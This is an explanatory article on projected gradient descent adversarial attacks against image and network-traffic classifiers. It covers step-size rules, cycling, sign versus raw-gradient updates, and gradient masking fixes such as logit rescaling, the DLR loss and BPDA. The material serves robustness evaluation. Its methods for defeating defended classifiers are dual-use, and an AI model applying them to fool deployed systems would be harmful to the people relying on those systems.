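# Step-size rules for projected gradient descent attacks under an L-infinity limit, and how they behave when gradients are noisy

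## What does a projected gradient descent attack do, and what does it measure?

A projected gradient descent (PGD) attack searches for a small change to an input, usually an image, that makes a neural network misclassify it. Researchers use it mainly to estimate how well a network withstands deliberate tampering. The attack changes the image in small steps, using the network's gradients to choose each one. After every step, it pulls the image back inside a fixed limit on how far any pixel may move from its original value. The person running the attack must choose the length of the steps, called the step size, and the best choice differs from network to network.

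The attack targets a classifier, a function that takes an image x and returns a probability for each class. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. Each image x is a list of numbers between 0 and 1. A colour image has three such numbers per pixel, but here "pixel" means any one of them. A loss function L(x, y) measures how badly the classifier does on an image x whose true class is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to y. It is close to 0 when that probability is close to 1, and grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0.

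Training changes a network's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. To do this, the attacker needs the input gradient g, which has one entry per pixel giving the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. An attacker with full access to the network can compute every entry in one backward pass.

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the network misclassifies it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines the L-infinity limit as allowing no individual pixel to change by more than a radius ε. The images within this limit form a box around the original, called the L-infinity ball, which is a square if the image has two pixels and a cube if it has three. A common radius is 8/255, which lets every pixel change by up to eight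 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, judged that changes of up to 16 levels look like slight noise, if people notice them at all.

Real attackers need not stay within an L-infinity limit, and Carlini and colleagues call this kind of limit "highly limited" as a picture of real threats. They defend its use by arguing that a network that fails against attacks within the limit will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too.

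The attack can now be stated as an optimisation problem:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over every change δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for each pixel i,

with the further condition that x + δ remains a valid image. Despite the word "descent", then, the attack climbs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the paper that made PGD the standard test, describe it as projected gradient descent on the negative of the loss, which comes to the same thing.

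The attacker wants the model to predict a wrong label, but the predicted label gives no useful gradient because it stays constant almost everywhere and then jumps. The attack therefore raises the loss, which is an imperfect substitute. With ten classes, a cross-entropy above ln 10 (about 2.30) guarantees a wrong prediction, because the true class then has a probability below one tenth and some other class must have a higher one. A cross-entropy below ln 2 (about 0.69) guarantees a correct prediction. Between those values either outcome is possible, so an attack can raise the loss substantially and still fail.

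### Why the step keeps only the sign of the gradient

If the loss is linear inside the box, a change δ raises it by g·δ, the sum of gᵢδᵢ over all pixels. Each pixel has its own limit, so the attacker can maximise each term separately by choosing +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. The best point in the box is therefore the corner ε·sign(g), which raises the loss by ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + …).

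For two pixels with a gradient of (3, −1) and ε = 8/255, the corner is (+8, −8) in brightness levels, and the gain is 8/255 × (3 + 1), or about 0.125. A step along the gradient itself, scaled so that its largest entry just reaches the limit, would be (+8, −2.67) and would gain only about 0.105, because it leaves most of the second pixel's allowance unused. Under the L-infinity limit, each pixel has its own allowance, so a pixel with a tiny gradient should move as far as one with a huge gradient. If the limit were on the Euclidean length of δ instead, the gradient direction would be the best one, because the pixels would share a single allowance.

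*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used this argument to explain why changes too small to see can have large effects. If the absolute gradient averages m over n pixel values, the linear gain is εmn, which grows with n even when ε is fixed. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. At ε = 8/255, an average absolute gradient of 0.01 per value gives a linear gain of about 0.96.

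The same paper turned the argument into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient once and jumps straight to the corner:

x_adv = x + ε·sign(g).

FGSM finds the worst case for logistic regression because the score is linear in the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

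Deep networks are not linear, and some are much further from linear than others. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the drop that the linear estimate predicts with the drop that one sign step achieves, using the gap in score between the true class and its nearest rival rather than the loss. At a radius of 1/255, the single step achieved a median of 92% of the predicted drop on DINO ViT-S/16 and 8% on ResNet-50, both pretrained image networks. On ResNet-50, an attack with many steps then added a further drop of 1.15 times the linear estimate. On a network like that, the gradient at the starting point is a poor guide to the far corner of the box, and recomputing it along the way helps.

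### From one step to many

Kurakin and colleagues applied FGSM repeatedly with a small step, clipping after each one. They called this the basic iterative method, though later papers mostly call it I-FGSM. Their step was one brightness level. As a rule of thumb, they set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, with ε measured in levels. For ε = 8 this gives ten steps, two more than the eight needed to reach the edge of the L-infinity ball. *Adapting Step-size* (Tao, Bao and colleagues, 2023) describes another option, which is to set the step to ε divided by the number of steps. The attack then cannot leave the ball, but it needs every step to reach the edge.

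The PGD update of Mądry and colleagues has the same form. Writing η for the step size and g(t) for the gradient at the current image x(t), it is

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + η·sign(g(t)) ],

where Π, the projection, returns the nearest point of the allowed set. For most shapes finding the nearest point takes some work. For a box it is trivial, because each pixel can be handled alone: if its new value exceeds xᵢ + ε, set it to xᵢ + ε; if it falls below xᵢ − ε, set it to xᵢ − ε; then do the same with the limits 0 and 1. Projection here is just clipping.

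This form of PGD differs from I-FGSM mainly in that it starts at a random point of the ball instead of at the original image. The attacker can run it several times from different points and keep the best result. Tao and colleagues point out that, since sign(gᵢ) equals gᵢ/|gᵢ|, a sign step is an ordinary gradient step in which every pixel has its own step size, η/|gᵢ|, recomputed at each iteration from the current gradient alone.

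In this run of the earlier two-pixel example, the attack starts from the original image, and pixel values are in brightness levels. The gradient stays at (3, −1) throughout. The radius ε is eight levels and the step is ε/4, or two levels. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used the same fraction with 20 iterations and described it as consistent with common practice.

| Step | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Total rise in loss |
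|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| 1 | 102 | 198 | 0.031 |
| 2 | 104 | 196 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 106 | 194 | 0.094 |
| 4 | 108 | 192 | 0.125 |

After four steps the attack reaches the corner that FGSM would have reached in one. A fifth step would move it to (110, 190), but clipping returns it to the corner at (108, 192). On a linear loss, the extra steps therefore don't improve on FGSM. They help only when the gradient changes along the way, but then its signs can also flip, which may make an attack with a fixed step size stall or cycle.

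The example also shows that the number of steps times the step size must be at least ε for the attack to get from the original image to a corner. From a random start, the corner may be almost 2ε away in some pixels, which takes eight steps of ε/4. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of two levels in training on CIFAR-10, which cover 14 of the 16 levels across the box.

Adversarial training, the defence that paper made standard, runs the same attack during training. At each update, the attack changes the training images to raise the loss, and the optimiser then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images. A poor step size can therefore weaken the defence as well as the test.

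### What robust accuracy measures

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) defines true robust accuracy as the share of test images that the network classifies correctly both unaltered and under every allowed change.

Nobody can check every allowed change by trying them all. Each value of a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels when ε = 8/255, which makes roughly 10 to the power 3,780 candidate images around a single photograph. Methods that prove robustness without enumeration exist, but they are expensive. What people report instead is robust accuracy under an attack, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after the attack has done its work. Attack success rate is the complementary figure, the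 share of attacked images for which the attack finds an adversarial example. If the attacker skips images that the network already gets wrong, then

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

When an attack finds an adversarial example for an image, it proves that the network is not robust there, and anyone can check this by running the network once. If the attack finds nothing, either no adversarial example exists or the search missed it. Measured robust accuracy counts every image where the attack fails as robust, so it is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy for that test set. A stronger attack can bring it closer to the true value. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because establishing it requires showing that no attack succeeds.

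In the CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues, stronger attacks lower the bound on a single network's robust accuracy. The network's clean accuracy was 87.3%. At a radius of eight levels, its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven PGD steps, and 45.8% under 20 PGD steps. The 20-step attack succeeded on about 48% of the images the network originally classified correctly. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

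The gap between the upper bound and the true robust accuracy is usually unknown. One exception is a network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Its designers built it so that proving robustness was feasible, and they verified a lower bound of 93.32%. The best upper bound for it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) was 93.96%, so the true value lies within a range of 0.64 percentage points.

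The gap may often be small. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at many different places with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better than PGD. They acknowledged that their experiments could not rule out isolated peaks with higher loss. The experiments also covered only networks with informative gradients, which some networks lack.

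A weak attack overstates the robustness of some networks more than others. Huang and colleagues ran L-infinity PGD against 42 pretrained image networks, first with 10 steps and then with 100. The share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack fell by 27.7 percentage points on ViT-B/16 and by 2.8 on DINO ViT-S/16. In their main experiment, which limited the Euclidean length of the change instead, this share after 10 steps had almost no rank correlation (−0.006) with how much it fell between 10 and 200 steps. A short test can therefore get the order of networks wrong as well as the level of robustness. Short tests are still tempting because the longer attack took 41 GPU-hours and the shorter one about two.

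Step size has the same kind of effect when the number of steps is fixed. Croce and Hein attacked published CIFAR-10 defences with 100 PGD steps and five restarts at each of three step sizes. The table shows robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 for three of the networks, which are named after the papers that introduced them. The last column shows the figure from AutoAttack, a stronger ensemble of four attacks.

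| Network | Step ε/10 | Step ε/4 | Step 2ε | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry et al. | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.04% |
| Shafahi et al. | 44.45% | 45.60% | 48.83% | 41.47% |
| Mustafa et al. | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% | 0.28% |

Step size hardly matters on the Mądry network. On the Mustafa network, the measured robust accuracy is almost four times as high with the smallest step as with the largest, and all three steps give figures far above the 0.28% that AutoAttack reached. The largest step gives the strongest of the three attacks on that network but the weakest on the other two. Croce and Hein suspect that defences vulnerable to such large steps have distorted the loss so badly that following the gradient in small steps fails, and that PGD with a step of 2ε works on them as a kind of informed random search.

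A step can also be too small to be useful. In tests on network traffic classifiers, *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports PGD runs with steps so short that the attack did worse than FGSM, the single-step method that PGD is supposed to improve on.

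## Why can a fixed step size stall even when the gradients are exact?

In a sign step, the step size alone determines how far each pixel moves, so exact gradients can't correct a badly chosen step size. An attack whose steps are too short runs out of iterations before it reaches the edge of the L-infinity ball, and one whose steps are too long keeps jumping over the best point. Taking the sign can also discard the only direction in which progress is possible, and then no step size helps, although the example that shows this is artificial.

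### Steps too short to reach the edge

In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarey attacked a small neural network that separates normal network connections from malicious ones. The UNSW-NB15 dataset describes each connection by 43 numerical features, which take the place of pixels. Rajhans and Khawarey scaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1 and tried ten radii, spaced evenly from 0 to 0.30. PGD always took ten steps. The table gives the network's accuracy averaged over these radii, so a higher figure means a weaker attack.

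| Attack | Step size | Farthest ten steps can move a feature | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | the full radius | (one step) | 0.713 |
| PGD | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
| PGD | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

With a step of 0.01, an attack that starts at the original record cannot move any feature by more than 0.10, so at a radius of 0.30 it searches only the inner third of each feature's allowed range. A step of 0.02 is large enough to reach the limit at radii up to 0.20. A step of 0.05 is the smallest that can reach it at every radius, and also the smallest that beats FGSM. *Adversarial flows* (2024) points out that FGSM never falls short of the limit because its single step moves by the full radius.

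Rajhans and Khawarey instead attribute the result to clipping at small radii, which they think keeps the attack away from the edge. But clipping puts an overshooting value exactly on the edge, and the table fits a shortfall at large radii much better. They also describe 0.01 as the largest radius divided by the number of steps, but that quotient is 0.03. They regard the effect as specific to rescaled tabular data, but an attack on images would fall short in the same way if its steps were as small relative to its radius.

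They recommend setting the step to ε divided by the number of steps, separately for each radius. This leaves no steps to spare, so one reversed step in ten leaves a feature two steps short of the edge. Both step sizes that beat FGSM were longer than this at every radius tested, so the experiment supports using longer steps than they recommend. It was a single run with one random seed, and the small difference in results between the two longest steps may be due to chance.

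An attack that can reach the edge of the ball is not necessarily strong. Huang and colleagues used steps of ε/4 and ε/10 in their ten-step runs, and the larger step gives more than enough reach. Increasing the number of steps to 100 still lowered robust accuracy by 27.7 points for ViT-B/16, 27.0 for Swin-Small and 25.7 for Swin-Base, because the attacks needed more steps to find the right part of the ball.

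### Steps too long to settle

Suppose the loss depends on one pixel and peaks at a brightness of 103. The attack starts at 100 and moves two levels per step. It goes to 102, where the gradient is positive, then to 104, where the gradient is negative, and then back to 102. It alternates between 102 and 104 for as long as it runs, always one level from the peak.

If the peak is rounded, the gradient at 102 is small, so an ordinary gradient step would be small too. A sign step doesn't shrink with the gradient. Once a sign-step attack is at a distance d from the peak, with d less than the step size η, the next step takes it to a distance η − d on the other side, and the one after that brings it back to d. The better of these two points can be up to η/2 from the peak. Halving the step therefore halves the worst case, but it also halves the distance the attack can cover in a given number of steps.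 This is the argument for starting with long steps and shortening them as the attack proceeds.

Sign descent with a fixed step size can stall even on a simple loss. *On Faster Convergence of Scaled Sign Gradient Descent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of x₁² + x₂², a round bowl. From the point (η/2, η/2), sign descent with any fixed step size η jumps to (−η/2, −η/2) and back forever. Li, Lin and colleagues instead multiply the step by the sum of the absolute gradient entries, so steps shrink as the gradient shrinks. On this bowl, with a multiplier of 1/8, each step from that starting point halves the remaining distance to the minimum. They prove that this method converges quickly on a class of well-behaved functions when the search is unconstrained.

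The L-infinity limit weakens this remedy because the best allowed point often lies on the edge of the ball, where some pixels still have large gradients pushing them outwards. Those pixels keep the sum large, so the step does not shrink for the pixels that need smaller steps to settle.

Doldo and colleagues sketch this situation in two dimensions. In the following example, the radius is eight levels and the step is two. The loss at any point is minus the squared distance from that point to a peak outside the ball, at +12 levels in pixel 1 and +3 in pixel 2.

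| Step | Change in pixel 1 | Change in pixel 2 | Gradient signs there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | +, + |
| 1 | +2 | +2 | +, + |
| 2 | +4 | +4 | +, − |
| 3 | +6 | +2 | +, + |
| 4 | +8 | +4 | +, − |
| 5 | +8 | +2 | +, + |
| 6 | +8 | +4 | +, − |

From step 4 on, each update pushes pixel 1 to +10 and clipping returns it to +8, while pixel 2 alternates between +4 and +2. The attack never reaches the best allowed point, (+8, +3). If the network misclassifies the image only in a small region around that point, the attack fails and the image is wrongly counted as robust.

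Doldo and colleagues often saw cycles on the boundary when they attacked real networks. Many had two points, like this one. Cycles of four or more points were much more common on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet, whose images are larger. They found no cycles in the interior of the ball and suspect that this is because nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to its boundary.

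Their measurements on one CIFAR-10 network also show that few pixels need to move in a cycle. During a cycle of length two, the cosine similarity between successive sign vectors settled near 0.7. The cosine similarity between two vectors of +1s and −1s is 1 minus twice the share of entries that differ, so about 15% of the pixels were reversing at every step. The other 85% kept the same sign throughout. They must have been at a limit, because otherwise they would have kept moving and the attack could not have returned to the same point every two steps.

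### Stopping a run that repeats itself

In plain PGD, the next image depends only on the current one, so an attack that returns to an earlier image will repeat the same loop indefinitely. More iterations cannot change the result, because the network has already classified every image in the loop correctly.

The argument holds only if the step size is fixed, the same image always gives the same gradient, and the update doesn't use earlier gradients. Under these conditions, if an image repeats, the run will never succeed, but an adversarial example may still exist elsewhere in the ball.

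Doldo and colleagues turned this into an attack called PGD with cycle detection. Storing every image would take too much memory, so after each step the program stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the current change δ. Their first version was slow because it copied all of δ from the graphics processor to the main processor to compute the hash. A faster version takes the dot product of δ and a fixed random vector, then hashes the resulting number.

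They tested it on 12 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist attack. Five classify ImageNet, four CIFAR-100 and three CIFAR-10. The attack ran for up to 1,000 iterations per image with a step size of ε/4, where ε was 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on both CIFAR datasets. On every network, robust accuracy was identical with and without cycle detection. The savings varied greatly, as these five networks show.

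| Network | Dataset | Robust accuracy | Iterations without detection | Iterations with detection | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R18_ddpm | CIFAR-10 | 59.61% | 5.97 million | 0.22 million | 96.38% |
| Swin-L | ImageNet | 59.27% | 29.40 million | 2.65 million | 91.00% |
| Carmon2019 | CIFAR-10 | 62.01% | 6.21 million | 3.37 million | 45.75% |
| ViT-B-ConvStem | ImageNet | 55.03% | 27.56 million | 16.07 million | 41.67% |
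| Improving_trades | CIFAR-100 | 40.22% | 4.05 million | 3.98 million | 1.68% |

The iteration counts show that the ordinary PGD runs already stopped once the attack succeeded, so these savings come only from stopping runs that cycle. On two CIFAR-100 networks the saving was below 2%, and the extra hashing made the runs up to 2% slower. At least half of the failed runs on those networks went through all 1,000 iterations without a repeat, so a long failed run is not always cycling.

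When the attack succeeds on an image, it usually does so within a few iterations. The median was three iterations on 11 of the networks and two on the other. The means ranged from about three to eight because a few images took much longer. Doldo and colleagues note that the PGD code in three popular software libraries, Foolbox, cleverhans and ART, does not check for success during the run, so it runs all the iterations even when the attack succeeds at the third.

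One way to gauge how much cycling weakens an attack is to compare fixed-step PGD with the more compute-intensive ensemble of attacks behind RobustBench's reported robust accuracy. The two results were within one percentage point of each other on all but one of the ImageNet networks, but the gap was up to three points on CIFAR-10 and up to seven on CIFAR-100. Doldo and colleagues also tried jumping to a new random starting point whenever a cycle appeared, with 500 iterations per image in total. This lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points across seven CIFAR networks, so escaping from cycles evidently did not help much on those networks. They also use these results to argue that fixed-step PGD can rival Auto-PGD, a variant that adapts its step size.

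### When the sign loses the way

A better step size can cure both short reach and oscillation. Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019), in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, constructed a problem where it cannot. They were studying sign steps as a way to train networks, so the task is to minimise a function, but climbing its negative would produce exactly the same steps. The function is

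f(x₁, x₂) = c|x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|, with c between 0 and 1,

and its lowest point is (0, 0).

At any point where x₁ + x₂ is positive, the gradient is (c + 1, c − 1), with signs (+, −), if x₁ is larger than x₂, and (c − 1, c + 1), with signs (−, +), if x₁ is smaller. Either way, a sign step adds η to one coordinate and subtracts η from the other, so x₁ + x₂ stays the same. The iterates therefore stay on one line and never reach the minimum, where the sum is 0. This holds for every sequence of step sizes, including any that shrinks.

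With c = 0.5 and a step of 0.2, an attack that starts at (1.3, 0.7) moves to (1.1, 0.9), then to (0.9, 1.1), and then alternates between those two points, where f is 1.2. Shorter steps would bring it closer to (1, 1), where f is 1, the lowest value on this line. Ordinary gradient steps would lower the sum of the coordinates by 2cη each time. Sign steps leave the sum unchanged because the term that pulls towards the minimum adds only c to each entry of the gradient, while the other term adds +1 or −1, which is always larger in size and so sets the sign.

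The published version has a small problem because it starts at (1, 1), which is on the crease where x₁ = x₂ and the function has no gradient. Karimireddy and colleagues use a subgradient there, which is a substitute slope for creases in convex functions. If the sign of zero is zero, as many programs define it, the subgradient at (1, 1) is (c, c), and the sign step moves straight toward the minimum. The result holds if the sign of zero is +1 or −1, or if the search starts off the crease and never lands on it.

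The crease also affects what we can conclude about neural networks from the example. If we round off the crease by replacing |x₁ − x₂| with √((x₁ − x₂)² + s²), where s is small, both entries of the gradient are positive in a narrow strip around the line x₁ = x₂. For c = 0.5, the strip covers differences between x₁ and x₂ of up to about 0.58s. An attack that lands in the strip moves towards the minimum, but one whose steps are too long keeps jumping across the strip. Whether the attack stalls then depends on its step length. Karimireddy and colleagues give a smooth counterexample, but it relies on random gradients.

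Many networks have creases because their most common building block, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), has a kink at zero. A sharp ridge running diagonally to the pixel axes could slow a sign-step attack badly. But to reproduce the example exactly, the gradient's sign would have to reverse for every pixel at every step, giving successive sign vectors a cosine similarity of −1. Doldo and colleagues measured a value near 0.7, which reflects a different kind of stall. Clipping would also disturb the trap, since the sum changes once one pixel stops at the edge and the other keeps moving. The example proves that sign steps have no general guarantee, but it gives little reason to think that attacks on real networks often fail this way.

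Karimireddy and colleagues fix the method with error feedback, which saves whatever part of the gradient the last sign step left out and adds it to the next gradient. In the example, the omitted part, which points towards the minimum, builds up until it changes one of the signs. Li and colleagues argue that this is roughly equivalent to ordinary gradient descent. If they are right, an attack may not need the sign at all.

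### Dropping the sign

*Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2021) keeps the Euclidean length of the sign step but points it along the gradient. In the paper's example of a peak inside the ball, I-FGSM oscillates while the new version gets close to the top. The main results are for adversarial examples made on one network and used against another, with reported gains of up to 27.5% for untargeted attacks.

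In the earlier two-pixel example, the gradient is constant at (3, −1). A step along the gradient with the same Euclidean length as the sign step (+2, −2) changes the pixels by about (+2.68, −0.89). This raises the loss more at first, but pixel 1 soon reaches its limit of eight levels. Pixel 2 then takes nine steps in total to reach its limit, compared with four using sign steps.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, observed the same lag on a defended CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255. After seven steps of ordinary PGD, 86.9% of the pixels were at the edge of the ball. When they used the raw gradient instead of its sign, only 59.1% reached the edge, and many others had barely moved. Robust accuracy was also higher, at 44.54% compared with 43.19% for ordinary PGD. They attribute part of the lag to clipping. If a large gradient pushes a pixel far past the edge, projection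 puts it back on the edge, and the information about the gradient's size is lost.

Their alternative, Raw Gradient Descent, keeps that record. It stores a hidden change h that may go beyond the limit, and clips a copy of it to get the image on which it computes the gradient:

h(t+1) = h(t) + η·g(x + clip(h(t))).

Here η multiplies the raw gradient, so it no longer sets how far a pixel moves at each step. Yang and colleagues start the unclipped perturbation h at zero, so h is always η times the sum of all the gradients so far, and the attack outputs only a clipped copy of h. One reversed gradient therefore doesn't move a pixel that many earlier gradients have pushed well past the limit. Suppose the radius is eight levels and h is +14 for some pixel. A gradient that lowers h by two takes it to +12, but the pixel stays at +8. An ordinary PGD step of two levels would have moved the pixel to +6.

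On the same network, Raw Gradient Descent lowered robust accuracy to 42.88% in seven steps, 0.31 points below PGD. Yang and colleagues then compared the two seven-step attacks across 19 combinations of network and radius, and Raw Gradient Descent was stronger in 17 and tied in two. Its largest advantage was 1.15 points. It helped more when they used it to generate images for adversarial training. A ResNet trained with five-step Raw Gradient Descent had 44.67% robust accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack, compared with 29.32% after training with five-step PGD, but its clean accuracy fell from 84.41% to 76.35%.

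Raw Gradient Descent's advantage over PGD for measuring robustness shrinks when the attack runs for more steps. At ε = 16/255, the gap between the two methods narrowed as Yang and colleagues went from five steps to 20. When they replaced the first two of Auto-PGD's 100 steps with their own update, robust accuracy fell by 0 to 0.33 points across 11 networks. Raw gradients are also hard to scale. Yang and colleagues searched for PGD's step size between 0.2ε and 2ε, but for Raw Gradient Descent they had to search from 1 to 30,000 and beyond, because input gradients are so small.

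Keeping the gradient's magnitudes, rather than only its signs, may sometimes even hurt. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers by reinforcement learning, which gave them small input gradients whose direction changes sharply from point to point. They ran a PGD attack with a limit on Euclidean length, which follows the gradient's direction without taking signs. After 250 steps, one such network kept 55.77% accuracy, while the same design with conventional training kept 5.00%. But the reinforcement-trained network's accuracy fell to 8.29% on adversarial examples made against the conventional network, so the direct attack had missed many that existed.

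Under an L-infinity limit of 8/255, where PGD uses the sign of the gradient, the two networks were almost equally weak, at 15.76% and 13.35%. Zou and colleagues conclude that taking the sign removes the information that their training method corrupts. Their comparison changes the shape and size of the ball along with the update rule, so it cannot isolate the effect of the sign, but it does suggest that gradient magnitudes are worth keeping only when they are informative.

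Later work has not settled on a replacement. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) replaces the sign with a scaling built from accumulated gradients. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps sign steps of a preset size and changes the loss instead. It compares two altered versions of one image. The first has a cross-entropy of 1.196 but fails to fool the network, because the true class is still the most likely, at 30%. The second has a lower cross-entropy, 1.057, but succeeds because a wrong class has 57% and the true class 35%. Between these two, an attack that maximized cross-entropy perfectly would select the version that fails.

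## Where do inaccurate gradients come from?

The stalls described so far can happen with exact gradients, but many attacks have to work with inexact ones. A gradient can vanish, leaving no sign to use for the step. It can be biased, with an error that remains however often the attacker recomputes it. Or it can be random, with an error that changes at every evaluation. Rescaling the network's outputs can restore a vanished gradient, a better approximation reduces bias, and averaging reduces only random error.

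Any of these errors can make a network look more robust than it is. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) say that a defence causes gradient masking if it "does not have useful gradients" for making adversarial examples. They examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on this effect. Their attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially.

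One warning sign of inaccurate gradients is a single-step attack that beats an iterative one. This sign isn't conclusive, because PGD also lost to FGSM on the network-traffic classifier when its steps were too short.

### Gradients that vanish

A classifier's last layer produces one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the image is then

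∇L = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ pₖ∇zₖ, summed over the wrong classes k.

When the network is very confident in the true class y, p_y is close to 1 and every coefficient is close to 0, so rounding can make the computed gradient inaccurate. Without rounding, the small coefficients would not hurt a sign step, because a gradient entry of 10⁻²⁰ has the same sign as one of 1.

Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, calculated the margins at which rounding removes terms from the gradient. They define the margin m as the true class's logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other logits, so the true class's probability is p_y = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Standard code adds e⁻ᵐ to 1, and in 32-bit arithmetic the sum rounds to exactly 1 once m exceeds about 16.6, so the coefficient of ∇z_y becomes exactly 0. The coefficients of the wrong classes stay nonzero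 until m is about 88, when they become too small to represent.

For logits of 9, −9 and −9, with the first class correct, the margin is about 17.3. The true-class coefficient should be about −3 × 10⁻⁸, but standard code returns 0. Each wrong class still gets the correct coefficient of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. An attack on this network would therefore follow a gradient that raises the wrong logits but leaves out the true one, which can give some pixels the wrong sign. Past a margin of 88, the whole gradient is zero, and an attack that takes the sign of zero to be zero doesn't move. Barron and colleagues were concerned with training. Their corrected code restores the missing coefficient, but only up to a margin of 88.

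Multiplying all the logits by the same number greater than 1 changes no prediction, but it widens the gaps between them. A network can therefore appear robust because its logits are large. Croce and Hein demonstrated this in 2020 on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. With the original logits, almost every gradient entry was zero and 100 steps of PGD achieved little. They then divided the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000, and found that rescaling alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. On the full test set, without rescaling, the network's robust accuracy was 79.67% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 40.22% under their AutoAttack ensemble.

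Their remedy was a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − the largest wrong logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by 100, which cancels. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither difference. With logits of 9, 7 and 4 and the first class correct, the DLR loss is −2/5 = −0.4, and it is still −0.4 if the logits are 900, 700 and 400. The cross-entropy falls from 0.13 to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and its gradient disappears with it. The DLR loss is positive only if the network misclassifies the image, so unlike cross-entropy it also shows directly whether the attack has succeeded.

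Rescaling the logits can also make cross-entropy gradients more accurate. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) divide the logits at every step by the gap between the two largest, then multiply them by a number t. A large t makes 1 − p_y vanish, and a small t shrinks the gradient directly. With two classes, the size of the gradient is proportional to t/(1 + eᵗ), which peaks at about t = 1.28. At t = 1 it is within 4% of the peak, so the exact choice should hardly matter.

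They retested Atzmon's network with 100 steps of PGD, using momentum and a shrinking step size. The ensemble figure for comparison is 39.77%.

| Loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 79.12% |
| DLR | 45.10% |
| Cross-entropy, rescaled with t = 1 | 40.15% |
| Cross-entropy, rescaled with the best t at each step | 40.12% |
| Largest wrong logit minus true logit | 40.07% |

The plain difference of logits did as well as any other loss. It contains no exponentials that could round to zero, and its scale does not affect a sign step.

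On the 14 other CIFAR-10 networks under the L-infinity limit, rescaling with the best t lowered robust accuracy by only 0.64 to 3.19 points compared with ordinary cross-entropy. Yu and colleagues attribute this drop to smaller rounding errors as well. But rescaling also changes how much weight the loss gives to each wrong class, and adversarially trained networks tend to be much less confident than Atzmon's, so rounding may not be the main reason for the drop on these networks.

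### Gradients that are biased

Some defences process the image with a function that has no useful derivative. For example, a defence might round every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image, so pixels at 100 and 102 both become 96. The derivative of the rounding is zero except at the jumps, where it does not exist, so an exact gradient contains no information.

Athalye and colleagues attack such defences with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defended network unchanged in the forward pass, but replaces the troublesome function in the backward pass with a smooth one that behaves similarly. If the function's output is close to its input, as with rounding, the simplest replacement is the identity, whose derivative is 1. The attacker then computes the classifier's gradient at the rounded image and uses it as if it were the gradient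 at the original.

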